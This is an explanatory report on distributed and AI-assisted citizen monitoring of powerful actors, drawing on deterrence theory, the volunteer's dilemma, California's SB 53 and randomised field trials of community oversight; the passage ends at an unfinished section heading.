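# Can Citizens Using AI Hold Powerful Actors to Account by Watching Them?

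## What is distributed monitoring of the powerful?

In distributed monitoring, many independent people or groups watch those who hold some kind of power and report on them, with no single authority in charge. Some writers call it peer monitoring. The watchers may be neighbours, journalists, customers or employees. The usual alternative is central oversight, in which a regulator, or an appointed evaluator with special access, inspects, tests or licenses the powerful.

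Different people can observe different things about a gas-fired power plant. Under *Recordkeeping, inspections, monitoring, and entry*, a section of the Clean Air Act, an inspector from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who presents credentials may enter the plant, copy its records and sample its emissions. The family across the road can hear the turbines and might smell the exhaust, but they aren't allowed past the fence. A satellite company can photograph the site and count the turbines, but its photos don't show which ones have permits. An employee in the control room knows which turbines ran last night and may know what the managers said about the permits, but could lose their job for repeating it.

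Several of these views exist for one real project, the gas turbines that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, uses to power its data centres near the border of Tennessee and Mississippi. Residents near the Mississippi plant complained of migraines, ringing ears and sleepless nights, and the mayor advised them to "consider selling", according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* (2026). A drone provided the view from above, and Simon (2026) used its images in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* to report that xAI was still defying EPA rules in Mississippi. Five months later, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported on communications between regulators and xAI's representatives, which showed that the company had installed 59 turbines for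 its Colossus 2 data centre project without federal clean air permits.

### Central oversight

In central oversight, the watcher is an official or someone an official has authorised. The watcher has access to whatever the law or a contract allows, and reports to a body that can impose a sanction or ask a court for one. A sanction is anything that penalises a wrongdoer, such as a fine, a prosecution, a dismissal, an election defeat or lost business.

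Besides visiting a plant, the EPA may order its owner to keep particular records, install monitoring equipment, take samples at fixed intervals and certify whether the plant complies. The public can see what the agency has collected, except for trade secrets, and an owner cannot claim emission data as a trade secret.

Officials who oversee AI companies have less access, at least in California. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, every three months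 unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law gives state officials no equivalent of the EPA inspector's right of entry, so they see only what a company sends them, what it publishes, and what individuals choose to report. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office that receives them must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information.

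Political scientists call it a "police patrol" when an authority goes looking for violations, and a "fire alarm" when it waits for someone on the spot to report them. The fire alarm comparison is useful partly because an alarm calls in a fire brigade, and people who discover a wrong often can't punish it themselves and need someone who can.

### The four practices

Most distributed monitoring falls into one of four practices. They differ in who watches, what the watchers can see and who hears what they find.

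| Practice | Who watches | What they can see | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sousveillance | People under an authority, such as a driver at a traffic stop | What happens in front of them | The public, the press, sometimes a court |
| Open-source investigation | Journalists, researchers, hobbyists | Material that anyone can lawfully obtain | Readers, regulators, courts |
| Whistleblowing | Current or former insiders | Internal documents, conversations and decisions | A regulator, the press or the public |
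| Citizen audit | Users, taxpayers or residents outside the body that they check | Accounts, services, the outputs of an AI system | The body itself, its funders or regulator, voters |
| Central oversight, for comparison | Regulators and appointed evaluators | Premises, records and systems that law or contract opens to them | An authority that can impose or seek a sanction |

The word **sousveillance** comes from the work of Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who built wearable computers and cameras. Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003), in *Sousveillance*, derived it from the French *sous*, below, and *veiller*, to watch. They described surveillance as organisations observing people, and sousveillance as people using the same instruments to observe those in authority. They called watching among equals, such as one citizen photographing another, "coveillance". In their best-known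 example of sousveillance, which was unplanned, a Los Angeles resident named George Holliday videotaped police officers beating Rodney King after a traffic stop in 1991. The uproar led to a trial of the officers, which ended without a conviction.

Much of the paper concerns performances that Mann and his students staged in 2001 in the streets and shops of a large Canadian city. They walked into stores wearing cameras, one of which had a flash and a loud click, to see how staff would react. Staff often objected, and they objected more in places with many surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewellery stores. The objections tended to fade when the wearer claimed to have no control over the device, or complained loudly into a headset to a supposed boss. The performers also asked staff, on hidden camera, about the dark domes on shop ceilings. Employees in one shop said the domes were temperature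 sensors, and a record store owner said they were light fixtures. Mann and colleagues described these encounters without counting them, so the paper is better evidence of how staff could react than of how often they did.

Mann saw sousveillance largely as a response to surveillance, a way to make shopkeepers and officials feel what their cameras did to others. He was not asking for the mutual transparency that the writer David Brin had proposed, in which everyone can watch everyone. Other writers have since used the word more loosely, for any recording of those in authority by those under it. This looser sense is more practical, since a person who films an arrest seldom has a view on surveillance in general. Van der Laarse and Neuman (2021) still found "sousveillance" too closely tied to protest against cameras, so they chose "inverse surveillance" as their name for citizens watching governments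 and large organisations in order to influence them.

**Open-source investigation** means finding facts in material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as satellite images, permits, videos and company documents. The investigator doesn't need to encounter the powerful. The fullest definition is in the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the law school of the University of California, Berkeley. It treats information as open if a member of the public can see, buy or request it without special legal status or breaking into anything.

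The definition covers material on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software, so long as nobody gained unauthorised access to it, but excludes information that an investigator gets by talking to another internet user. Leaked and hacked files are an awkward case because anyone can read them once they are online, but law or ethics may restrict what an investigator does with them. OHCHR wrote for investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses, and its standards may be stricter than those of journalists or campaigners. The method has much the same appeal for all of them, because it lets them work from a distance, while events are still going on, and without the consent of the government or company concerned.

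**Whistleblowing.** A whistleblower is an insider, such as a current or former employee, who discloses wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, the press or the public. In the power plant example, the employee could know whether the managers understood that they needed a permit, which the three outside watchers could not.

The legal meaning of "whistleblower" is usually narrower than the everyday one. The special protections in California's SB 53 cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They apply when those employees take concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they go to the press. Other employees keep whatever protection the state's general whistleblower law gives them.

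A **citizen audit** is a check of accounts, services or an AI system by people outside the body that runs it. An auditor has a standard to check against, unlike someone filming whatever happens in the street. Villagers might compare the wages in a road project's ledger with what the labourers say they received. Job applicants might send the same CV to a hiring program under different names and compare the answers. A power plant's neighbours can compare its emissions with the legal limits, because the emission data that the EPA collects is public.

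The law has a good deal of influence on what watchers can do with their findings. The U.S. Code's *Citizen suits*, another section of the Clean Air Act, allows any person, with some exceptions, to bring a civil action, even against the federal government. A citizen suit is a lawsuit that a private party may bring to enforce a public law. A neighbour who believes that a plant is breaking the Act can therefore go to court even if a regulator is unwilling to sue.

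SB 53 has no such provision for its safety rules. Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but according to AGORA's copy of the law, the office "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from the public.

### Who the powerful are

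This report considers two groups of powerful actors. The first is frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and it counts a developer as large if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. People outside the company cannot directly observe a training run, and much of what matters about a new model happens before they can use it.

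The other group consists of officials and owners who use AI to act with fewer people. A ministry that wanted to read a million letters once had to hire readers, and an employer who wanted to watch every worker had to pay supervisors. Van der Laarse and Neuman, drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, noted that only those with extensive resources, such as a police force that could patrol, could once carry out large-scale surveillance. Those readers, supervisors and police officers could also refuse an order or talk about it afterwards. If software does their work, fewer people know what is going on and could become whistleblowers.

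The two groups overlap. The owner of an AI company may use its models to run the rest of a business, and a government may buy from a developer it is also supposed to regulate.

### What AI-assisted monitoring covers

Monitoring is AI-assisted when the watchers use AI tools themselves. A resident might use one to search thousands of pages of permits for a company's name, or to draft a complaint in the form a regulator accepts. An investigator might use one to work out where a photograph was taken from the line of a ridge or the lettering on a shop. Face-matching software compares a face in a video with a collection of portraits and returns the most likely names.

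The hope behind distributed monitoring is that a few people with software can do what once took an institution. Van der Laarse and Neuman wrote that watching data, videos or images no longer needs "hundreds of eyes", and they expected individuals to benefit as well as organisations. They acknowledged that their view was utopian, and their essay proposes a research project but reports no results. The people being watched can also use software to save labour.

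### Harassment, noise and capture

Monitoring becomes harassment when the watchers pursue a person rather than wrongdoing. Someone who can find an official's undeclared house can also find a private citizen's home. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026), which calls for ethical rules in open-source intelligence (OSINT), lists stalking, impersonation and the exposure of intimate information among the possible abuses. The watchers may also target the wrong person. A report or match that points to someone or something innocent is a false positive, and the person it names can face consequences long before anyone checks it.

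Noise is the mass of reports that are false, trivial, duplicated or impossible to check, and that make the important ones hard to find. In 2020, OHCHR already counted this among the greatest challenges for investigators, who had to find and verify relevant material in a growing volume of photographs and videos, some of them tampered with or wrongly attributed.

Capture happens when those being watched, or another powerful party, turn a monitoring system to their own purposes. A company might pay for a friendly audit, or a government might direct an angry crowd at its critics. Central oversight can also be captured, and Congress wrote the Clean Air Act with that risk in mind. Before the EPA inspects a plant under a standard that a state has adopted, it must normally notify the state's air pollution agency. The Act forbids the agency from using the notice to warn the plant's owner, and if the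 EPA has reason to believe that state officials are doing so, it may inspect without telling them.

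## When does being watched change what powerful people do?

An official tempted by a bribe will probably compare its value with the possible consequences of taking it. The economist Gary Becker built the standard economic theory of deterrence on that comparison in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort on something else. He meant the theory to cover all violations, including tax evasion and traffic offences, so it extends easily to abuses of power.

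### Gain, chance and sanction

Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Here Y is the income from the offence, including any pleasure in it, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the chance of conviction, and U is the value that the offender puts on each outcome. For someone who cares only about the average result, this reduces to a simple rule. If G is the gain from an abuse and S is the size of the sanction, the threat of punishment deters the abuse when

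G < p × S

Becker described p as the chance that someone discovers the offence and the authorities catch and convict the offender. In distributed monitoring, different people often take these steps. Someone has to detect and report the abuse, someone has to verify the report, and someone has to impose a sanction. The chance of punishment is the chance of detection, times the chance that a detected abuse is verified, times the chance that a verified abuse leads to a sanction.

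Suppose an official gains 10 from an abuse and would lose 100 if punished. Citizens with phones and search tools detect 90% of such abuses, and journalists verify 80% of those. The only body that can punish the official acts in 5% of the verified cases.

| Case | Detection | Verification | Sanction | Expected cost to the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
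| Perfect detection | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4 |
| More likely sanction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 21.6 |

At the starting point, the official expects to gain 10 from the abuse and lose 3.6, so the abuse is in the official's interest. Perfect detection hardly changes that. Raising the chance of a sanction to 0.3 makes the expected loss larger than the gain, as would any chance above about 0.14.

These numbers are invented, and different ones could make watching look more effective. If a strict regulator punished half of all verified abuses but people detected only one abuse in ten, the expected penalty would be 4. Perfect detection would raise it to 40. AI tools that help citizens find wrongdoing should therefore matter most where an authority is willing to act but doesn't know where to look.

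In theory, a harsher sanction would also work. In the starting case, the official's penalty would have to rise from 100 to about 280. Becker pointed out that a state can save money by catching few offenders and punishing them severely, and he thought this might explain the harsh sentences of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries in English-speaking countries. Judges, however, commonly believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's theory that is true only if offenders like taking risks, but the studies he cited, of seven serious crimes in the United States, usually found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect. Findings about crimes such as burglary and car theft may not apply well to ministers and chief executives, though.

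Officials can suffer losses even if they are never convicted. Becker noted that his formula could include the losses from arrests and trials that end in acquittal, and for a politician it might also include weeks of bad headlines. In the starting case, a loss of about 9 from exposure each time someone verified an abuse would be enough to deter the official, even if the courts stayed as weak as before.

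Innocent people can suffer the same sanctions, which is unfair and also weakens deterrence. If an honest official has a 15% chance of facing the full sanction because of a false positive, the expected loss from staying honest is 15. Even with the more likely sanction in the table, abusing power adds only 6.6 to that loss, which is less than the gain of 10. Becker said in a later lecture that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people.

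### The volunteer's dilemma

A detection rate of 90% depends on witnesses reporting the abuses they see. But reporting takes time and may provoke revenge, and each witness may hope that somebody else will do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and linked it to psychologists' work on the "diffusion of responsibility" among bystanders.

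In the game, n watchers see the same abuse, and each decides whether to report it without knowing what the others will do. If at least one watcher reports, every watcher gains b. Each watcher who reports also loses c, which is smaller than b.

A lone watcher will always report, since b − c is better than nothing. With two or more, the best choice depends on the others. Reporting is a waste if someone else has done it, and silence is a mistake if nobody has. If all the watchers behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to stay silent with a probability q that makes the two options equally good:

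- Reporting brings b − c for certain.
- Silence brings b unless the other n − 1 watchers are all silent too, so on average it is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)).
- Setting the two equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
- The chance that all n watchers stay silent is q^n, which is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The exponent n/(n−1) is 2 for two watchers and falls towards 1 as n grows. Because c/b is less than 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so the chance that nobody reports rises with the number of watchers. That chance falls as c falls.

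If the burden of reporting is half as large as the benefit, the chance that nobody reports is 0.25 with two watchers and about 0.46 with ten, because each of the ten watchers reports only about 7% of the time. If the burden is a twentieth of the benefit, the chance that all ten stay silent is only about 0.04. Reducing the burden therefore does more good in this model than adding watchers. An AI tool might reduce it by drafting a complaint or finding the right office to send it to, but legal protection probably matters more for an employee who could be sacked.

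The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of providing what would benefit all their members, and *Let George Do It* presents Diekmann's game as a simple model of that problem. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, found that the chance of nobody acting still rises with the number of players if the rules are changed so that only one of the volunteers has to bear the burden.

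Some of what the model leaves out makes crowds look worse than they are. Everyone in the game has already seen the abuse, but in real life a larger crowd is more likely to include someone who notices it. If each passer-by has a 10% chance of noticing, one passer-by will miss the abuse 90% of the time, but twenty will all miss it only about 12% of the time. Real watchers can also talk to each other and agree on who will file the complaint. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied what happens when players can see whether others have acted, so each must decide how long to wait. In laboratory versions of the game, people have volunteered more often than the formula predicts.

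The model also assumes that one report is enough and that the risk to each person who reports is fixed. But an investigator may want a second witness before believing the first. Fifty complainants are also harder to punish than one, and if the risk to each falls steeply enough as more people come forward, a larger group can be more likely to act. A powerful person may, however, raise the risk by threatening whoever speaks first.

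### Fire alarms and teeth

The authority that receives reports has to decide how much to rely on them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the distinction between police patrols and fire alarms to describe how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. Congress's patrols include reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

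McCubbins and Schwartz thought fire alarms were the more efficient choice for Congress because other people do the work of watching. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, add that an agency may behave better simply because it expects someone to raise the alarm, so a quiet Congress hasn't necessarily given up on oversight. Politicians also have self-interested reasons to prefer alarms. According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), alarms attract headlines, while routine monitoring takes time and effort and brings little political reward.

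Fire alarms depend on the interests of the people who raise them. If an agency wrongly denies someone a benefit, that person will complain, but someone who wrongly receives one won't, so Congress hears about only one of the agency's two kinds of mistake. A watcher with extreme views may complain so often that the authority stops listening. Cameron and Gordon studied alarms in elections, where a challenger has a strong incentive to search the incumbent's record for misdeeds. They concluded that a challenger's accusations could be very informative if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call them fake, and voters will often ignore them.

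Outsiders also can't describe some wrongs well enough to be useful. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that regulation becomes biased and inconsistent when the signals reaching politicians are too crude for a complex field. Frontier AI development is likely to be such a field. Neighbours can report a noisy turbine, but they can't tell when a company has skipped a safety test on an unreleased model.

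Watching officials also achieves little if nobody acts on what it reveals. In *Social Accountability* (2015), the political scientist Jonathan Fox drew on 25 quantitative evaluations, many of them field experiments, of attempts to make public services answer to citizens. "Tactical" projects gave local people information and relied on them to pressure officials. "Strategic" projects combined several methods, made it safer for people to act together, and worked alongside reforms that helped the government respond. Fox found mixed results for tactical projects and much more promising ones for strategic projects. He called citizens' demands "voice" and the state's institutional capacity to respond to them "teeth".

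One of his examples comes from India, where a national law guarantees work to rural people and provides for public hearings, called social audits, on how the programme is run. Activists in Rajasthan had invented these hearings, but local politicians there blocked the state government's efforts to hold them. The government of Andhra Pradesh bypassed local politicians and used its own bureaucracy to hold hearings repeatedly across the state. The programme performed better there than in states that never held the audits or let others take control of them.

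Fox summed up his conclusion as "voice needs teeth to have bite – but teeth may not bite without voice". Diekmann's game and the deterrence formula together suggest that this is partly because witnesses have more reason to report an abuse when they expect action to follow. Suppose that punishing an official would be worth 40 to each of ten watchers and that making a report costs 1. With a 0.8 chance of verification and a 0.05 chance of a sanction after that, the expected benefit of a report is 1.6, and there is a 59% chance that nobody makes one. If the chance of a sanction rises to 0.3, the expected benefit is 9.6 and the chance that nobody reports falls to about 8%. For an official who faces a sanction of 100, the expected penalty for the abuse rises from about 1.6 to about 22. A sixfold increase in the chance of a sanction raises the expected penalty more than thirteenfold because watchers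 also become more likely to report.

Fox was careful not to call his cases proof of a general rule. He also sorted the projects after their results were in, which makes it easier to find a pattern.

Aston and Zimmer Santos (2022), in *Social Accountability and Service Delivery Effectiveness*, were more sceptical about sanctions. They examined 11 earlier reviews and 35 individual cases. In half of the cases, sanctions or the threat of them were probably linked to short-term improvements, such as more staff or better infrastructure, but these almost never lasted. Close to half of the cases also had substantial negative effects, including reprisals against whistleblowers and conflict between staff and patients. About a quarter of the cases involved collaboration, at least for a time or in some places, and on average this worked slightly better than emphasising sanctions.

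Those cases are mostly about services such as schools and clinics, where staff and users must keep dealing with each other. Collaboration may be less promising with a minister or a company that profits from the abuse. But Aston and Zimmer Santos also found that the people sanctioned were often weaker than is commonly assumed, so a monitoring system can produce many sanctions without reaching anyone powerful. Absent nurses and teachers lost pay, officials lost their posts, and contractors had to cover the cost of rejected materials.

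### Can mutual visibility restrain the powerful?

David Brin, an advocate of mutual transparency, put more faith in watching. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his 1990s book *The Transparent Society*, he asks readers to imagine two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one city only the police see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can view any camera, including those in police headquarters and in the room where officers control the system. An officer in the second city follows the rules carefully when she arrests a teenage shoplifter, because she knows that many people may be watching.

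Brin thought that cameras and databases would spread whatever the law said, and that the only open question was who would control them. He argued that criticism is the only known cure for error, and that leaders especially hate hearing it. He believed free societies succeed because they have learned to hold the powerful accountable anyway, and that giving everyone access to the cameras would extend that habit. He admitted that his comparison of the two cities might be a gross oversimplification.

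The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) objected in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* that being equally visible to each other does not give people equal power. In his example, a police officer stops someone and demands identification. The officer can use the name to search police databases, open a record or put the person on a watch list. The person gains no comparable power by asking for the officer's identification in return.

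Schneier suggested treating existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth. He gave no figures, but if, for example, a citizen has an exponent of 1 and a police force has an exponent of 3, two units of information are worth 2 to the citizen and 8 to the police. If each gets four units, the values are 4 and 64. Both now know more, but the gap in value has grown from 6 to 60.

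He therefore wanted openness mostly from government, because he argued that forcing it on government narrows the gap in power, while forcing it on ordinary people widens the gap. He supported cameras trained on police officers, and described the case of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned him, and the defence then produced the recording. Prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective was separately indicted for perjury. In terms of the deterrence formula, the recording provided detection and made verification easy, but the courts still had to impose the sanction.

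Brin's reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, argued that secrecy helps the powerful even more than information does. Brin also asked who would decide which people are powerful enough to watch. He thought elites would probably control the definition and exploit every exception to it. This is a problem for one-way openness, although laws on public records and open meetings already draw such a line by applying to government bodies.

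Brin answered that citizens can raise their own exponent. They can pool their influence in campaign groups and benefit from setting elites against each other, such as regulators against business magnates or trial lawyers against large corporations. In the example above, a group that raised the citizen's exponent from 1 to 2 would make four units of information worth 16 instead of 4. That is still well short of 64, but a regulator or court on the citizen's side might make up the difference.

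This answer accepts more of Schneier's objection than Brin admitted. Regulators and trial lawyers first have to detect wrongdoing, but they restrain companies because they can then make it expensive. The officer in Brin's second city has reason to be careful if a viewer can complain to someone with power over her career. If no such person exists, she may get used to being watched and stop being careful.

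Brin's scheme also faces the volunteer's dilemma, since each resident of a city may leave the watching to others. When the magazine Switch asked him how people would find the time, he suggested that they might join groups to do it. Brin (2026) later proposed having AI systems compete, so that they might "hold each other accountable" as rival lawyers, businesses and scientists do. Software could watch for longer than any volunteer, but his short essay doesn't explain who would check the software's accusations or act on them.

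## What have field experiments on citizen monitoring found?

Fox already knew how his projects had turned out when he sorted them into tactical and strategic ones, which could have biased the sorting. Randomised trials avoid this problem because researchers draw lots to decide which villages, clinics or factories will face more scrutiny, and compare them with the rest. If the first group behaves better, by more than chance would explain, the scrutiny is probably the reason. Most of these trials concern village officials, nurses and factory managers, who have far less power than a minister or the head of an AI company.

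### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared monitoring by government auditors with monitoring by ordinary villagers in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant. In each village, an elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and received the money in three instalments. To get the second and third, it had to explain its spending to an open village meeting.

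After the teams finished the roads, engineers dug samples from each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost and compared that with what the village said it had spent. On average, about 24% of the money was missing. Some sand always blows off a truck, so he also built four short test roads to measure how much material disappears when nobody steals.

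Normally a village had about a 4% chance of an audit by the national audit agency. In 283 villages chosen by lottery, Olken's staff announced before building began that an audit was certain. Missing spending was 27.7% in villages without this warning and 19.2% in villages with it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data, runs from a reduction of about 17 percentage points to no reduction. On a broader measure that included culverts and retaining walls, the reduction was 9.1 points and less likely to be due to chance. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, the result is more impressive because many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt.

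The auditors had little power to punish. They found at least one fault in 90% of the villages, but most were missing receipts or skipped procedures, which would not have convicted anyone. They did present their findings at a village meeting, though, and the audits worked best where the village head would face an election within two years. Fear of the audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself, since villages that the auditors visited during construction did no better, as far as Olken could tell, than those they visited only after he had taken his measurements. Some officials may have found another way to profit, since relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road if the village faced an audit.

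The citizens' part of the trial centred on village meetings. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. In about two-thirds of the villages, Olken's team had 300 or 500 invitations sent out before each meeting. In half of these villages, the invitations included an anonymous comment form, and a team member read out a summary of the replies.

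The invitations alone raised attendance by about 40% and made villagers somewhat more likely to discuss corruption, but only 3% of all meetings led to a serious step such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back. Invitations alone reduced missing spending by about 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 9 points to an increase of 5. That range overlaps considerably with the range for audits, so the trial is weaker evidence that auditors outperform citizens than its headline figures suggest.

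The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the method of calculation, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Olken thought the difference was mainly about incentives. A labourer who recovers stolen wages can keep them, while better gravel benefits the whole village, so each resident can leave the complaining to others. Olken also noted that villagers' suspicions of corruption matched overpriced materials but not missing wages. However, nearly all the missing money came from exaggerated quantities, which their suspicions didn't match either. Villagers may have been unable to tell how much rock was in the road.

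The effect of the comment forms depended on who handed them out. When schools sent them home with children, missing spending fell by between 5 and 9 percentage points, although the estimate was not always statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, missing spending did not fall. Replies in those villages were more favourable even though more money was missing, which suggests that the heads gave the forms to people who liked the project.

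Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and reached a more favourable view of the villagers' monitoring. They found that the invitations and comment forms greatly reduced missing spending in villages with no audit, but that this effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people put less effort into monitoring when they know a competent authority is already doing it. If so, combining citizen monitoring with central oversight may achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, and citizens would be most useful in places that inspectors don't reach.

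Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468, so the audits were good value even though a fifth of the money was still missing. Olken suggested that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit for much less money.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

In 2005 the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson began a trial with 50 rural clinics in Uganda, where about half the staff were absent on a typical day. For 25 of the clinics, local organisations held meetings with residents, with staff, and then with both together. They handed out report cards comparing each clinic with others, explained what patients were entitled to, and helped the two sides agree on a plan that residents could use to monitor the staff.

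J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* summarises the results, which were remarkable for a programme of meetings. Staff absence was 13 percentage points lower than in the comparison clinics, where it was 47%, and patients waited 12 minutes less. For every 1,000 live births, 97 children died before the age of five, against 144 in the comparison areas. Under-five mortality was still 23% lower four years later.

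The researchers then tried the same meetings without report cards at another group of clinics, and the meetings had little effect. Residents without report cards mostly asked for things the clinic staff could not provide, such as more funding or punctual deliveries of medicine. Residents with report cards concentrated on absences, opening hours and waiting times, which the staff could change themselves.

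In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) copied the original programme as closely as they could in a much larger trial. It began in 2014 and covered 187 clinics and 7,288 households. After 20 months, the quality of care had improved by 0.070 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.122) and patients' satisfaction by 0.077 (0.029 to 0.124). A standard deviation measures how much results normally vary, and researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 weak.

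Much of the improvement in care came from a better supply of medicines. Clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to run out of important drugs, possibly because staff ordered them on time or stole fewer of them. If drug shortages were left out of the measure of quality, the gain would no longer be statistically significant. Raffler and colleagues found no overall effect on child deaths or on how often people used the clinics.

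They also found that residents did not monitor the staff any more than before, and could rule out an increase of more than about 0.06 standard deviations. Fewer than one household in five had heard of the community meetings, but the average meeting drew about 100 people, which might have been enough to put pressure on a small clinic.

Raffler and colleagues think the two trials had different results mainly because child mortality in Uganda had fallen in the meantime. Nationally, deaths before the age of five had dropped from 117 to 59 per 1,000 live births, which left fewer for a better clinic to prevent. The programme did reduce child mortality in the parts of their trial where it had been highest at the start. They also compared similar programmes in six settings and found that health improved most where it had been worst.

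Chance is another possible explanation. Björkman and Svensson had only 25 clinics in each group, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have shifted the averages a lot. Large effects in small trials often shrink in larger repeat trials, but the death rate stayed lower for four years, which is evidence against a fluke.

Neither explanation gives much support to the idea that citizens made the staff behave better. Of the trials that Raffler and colleagues compared, only Björkman and Svensson's found an increase in citizen pressure. In Sierra Leone, child deaths fell without such an increase, perhaps because more people started going to clinics.

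In the later Ugandan trial, patients had almost no way to punish a bad nurse, and Raffler and colleagues suspect that patients therefore found monitoring pointless. Local government officials had some authority over the staff, and the programme's effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where those officials attended the meetings. But the officials chose which meetings to attend, so they may have gone to places that would have done well anyway.

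### Complaints about Chinese factories

In China, monitoring detects pollution violations but does little to deter them. The environment ministry collects hourly emissions data from 24,620 large plants, which produce more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions, and publishes the data online in real time. More than a third of those plants still broke pollution standards in 2019.

Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, tested whether complaints would help. Every day for eight months, they checked which plants had broken a standard the day before. If a plant was in a group the lottery had selected for complaints, a citizen volunteer complained. Some volunteers complained privately to the regulator or the company, while others posted the complaint to the regulator on Weibo, a social media platform like Twitter. Regulators already had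 the pollution data, so the complaints added only evidence that someone objected.

Public complaints reduced violations by more than 60% compared with plants that received no complaints, while private complaints in almost the same words reduced them by about 25%. At plants that faced public complaints, the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in emissions fell by 12.2%, and a standard measure of water pollution fell by 3.7%. Most of the improvement came from plants that had often broken the rules before.

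Because the wording was so similar, this comparison comes closest of any in these trials to isolating the effect of publicity. Buntaine and colleagues also varied the amount of publicity by adding ten "likes" and "shares" to some of the Weibo posts, which would otherwise have received fewer than one on average. Regulators became 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site. A campaign with very few supporters could benefit from this effect, but so could anyone who buys fake likes and shares.

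Complaints about some factories might have drawn inspectors away from others. To check, the researchers made 95% of factories eligible for complaints in some cities and 70% in the rest. They found no sign that the remaining factories polluted more as a result. The air in the 95% cities contained 3.5% less sulphur dioxide than the air in the 70% cities, but the difference was only marginally significant.

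The regulators had the power and a reason to act. Local environmental agencies must investigate complaints made through the official hotline and can fine the polluter. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints seem to have made regulators worry less about economic growth and more about unrest over pollution. A regulator that doesn't fear unrest, or that needs a court's approval to act, might respond less.

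### Forests and other shared resources

In the Peruvian Amazon, satellites already detected forest loss, but the warnings rarely reached residents in time to stop it. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling*, studied a programme that sent monthly alerts to indigenous communities and trained and paid local monitors to patrol the places the alerts identified. A lottery assigned the programme to 39 of 76 communities. Each community decided how to respond to what its monitors found.

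Rainforest Foundation US, a partner in the project, reported that deforestation was 52% lower than in the comparison communities in the first year and 21% lower in the second. The reductions were largest where illegal gold miners, loggers and coca growers posed the most immediate threat. Both percentages are imprecise because there were so few communities and forest loss varied so much between them. The programme combined alerts, training, patrols and pay, so the trial can't show which of these reduced deforestation. Pay may have mattered a lot, because a paid monitor has less reason to wait for somebody else to volunteer.

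This trial was one of six coordinated trials of community monitoring of natural resources, with the others in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia and Uganda. Rainforest Foundation US reported that a pooled analysis found monitoring reduced overuse. This is some of the more encouraging evidence for citizen monitoring, but not all of it concerns powerful actors, because the person taking too much water or timber may be a neighbour with no more influence than the person watching.

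### Informing voters

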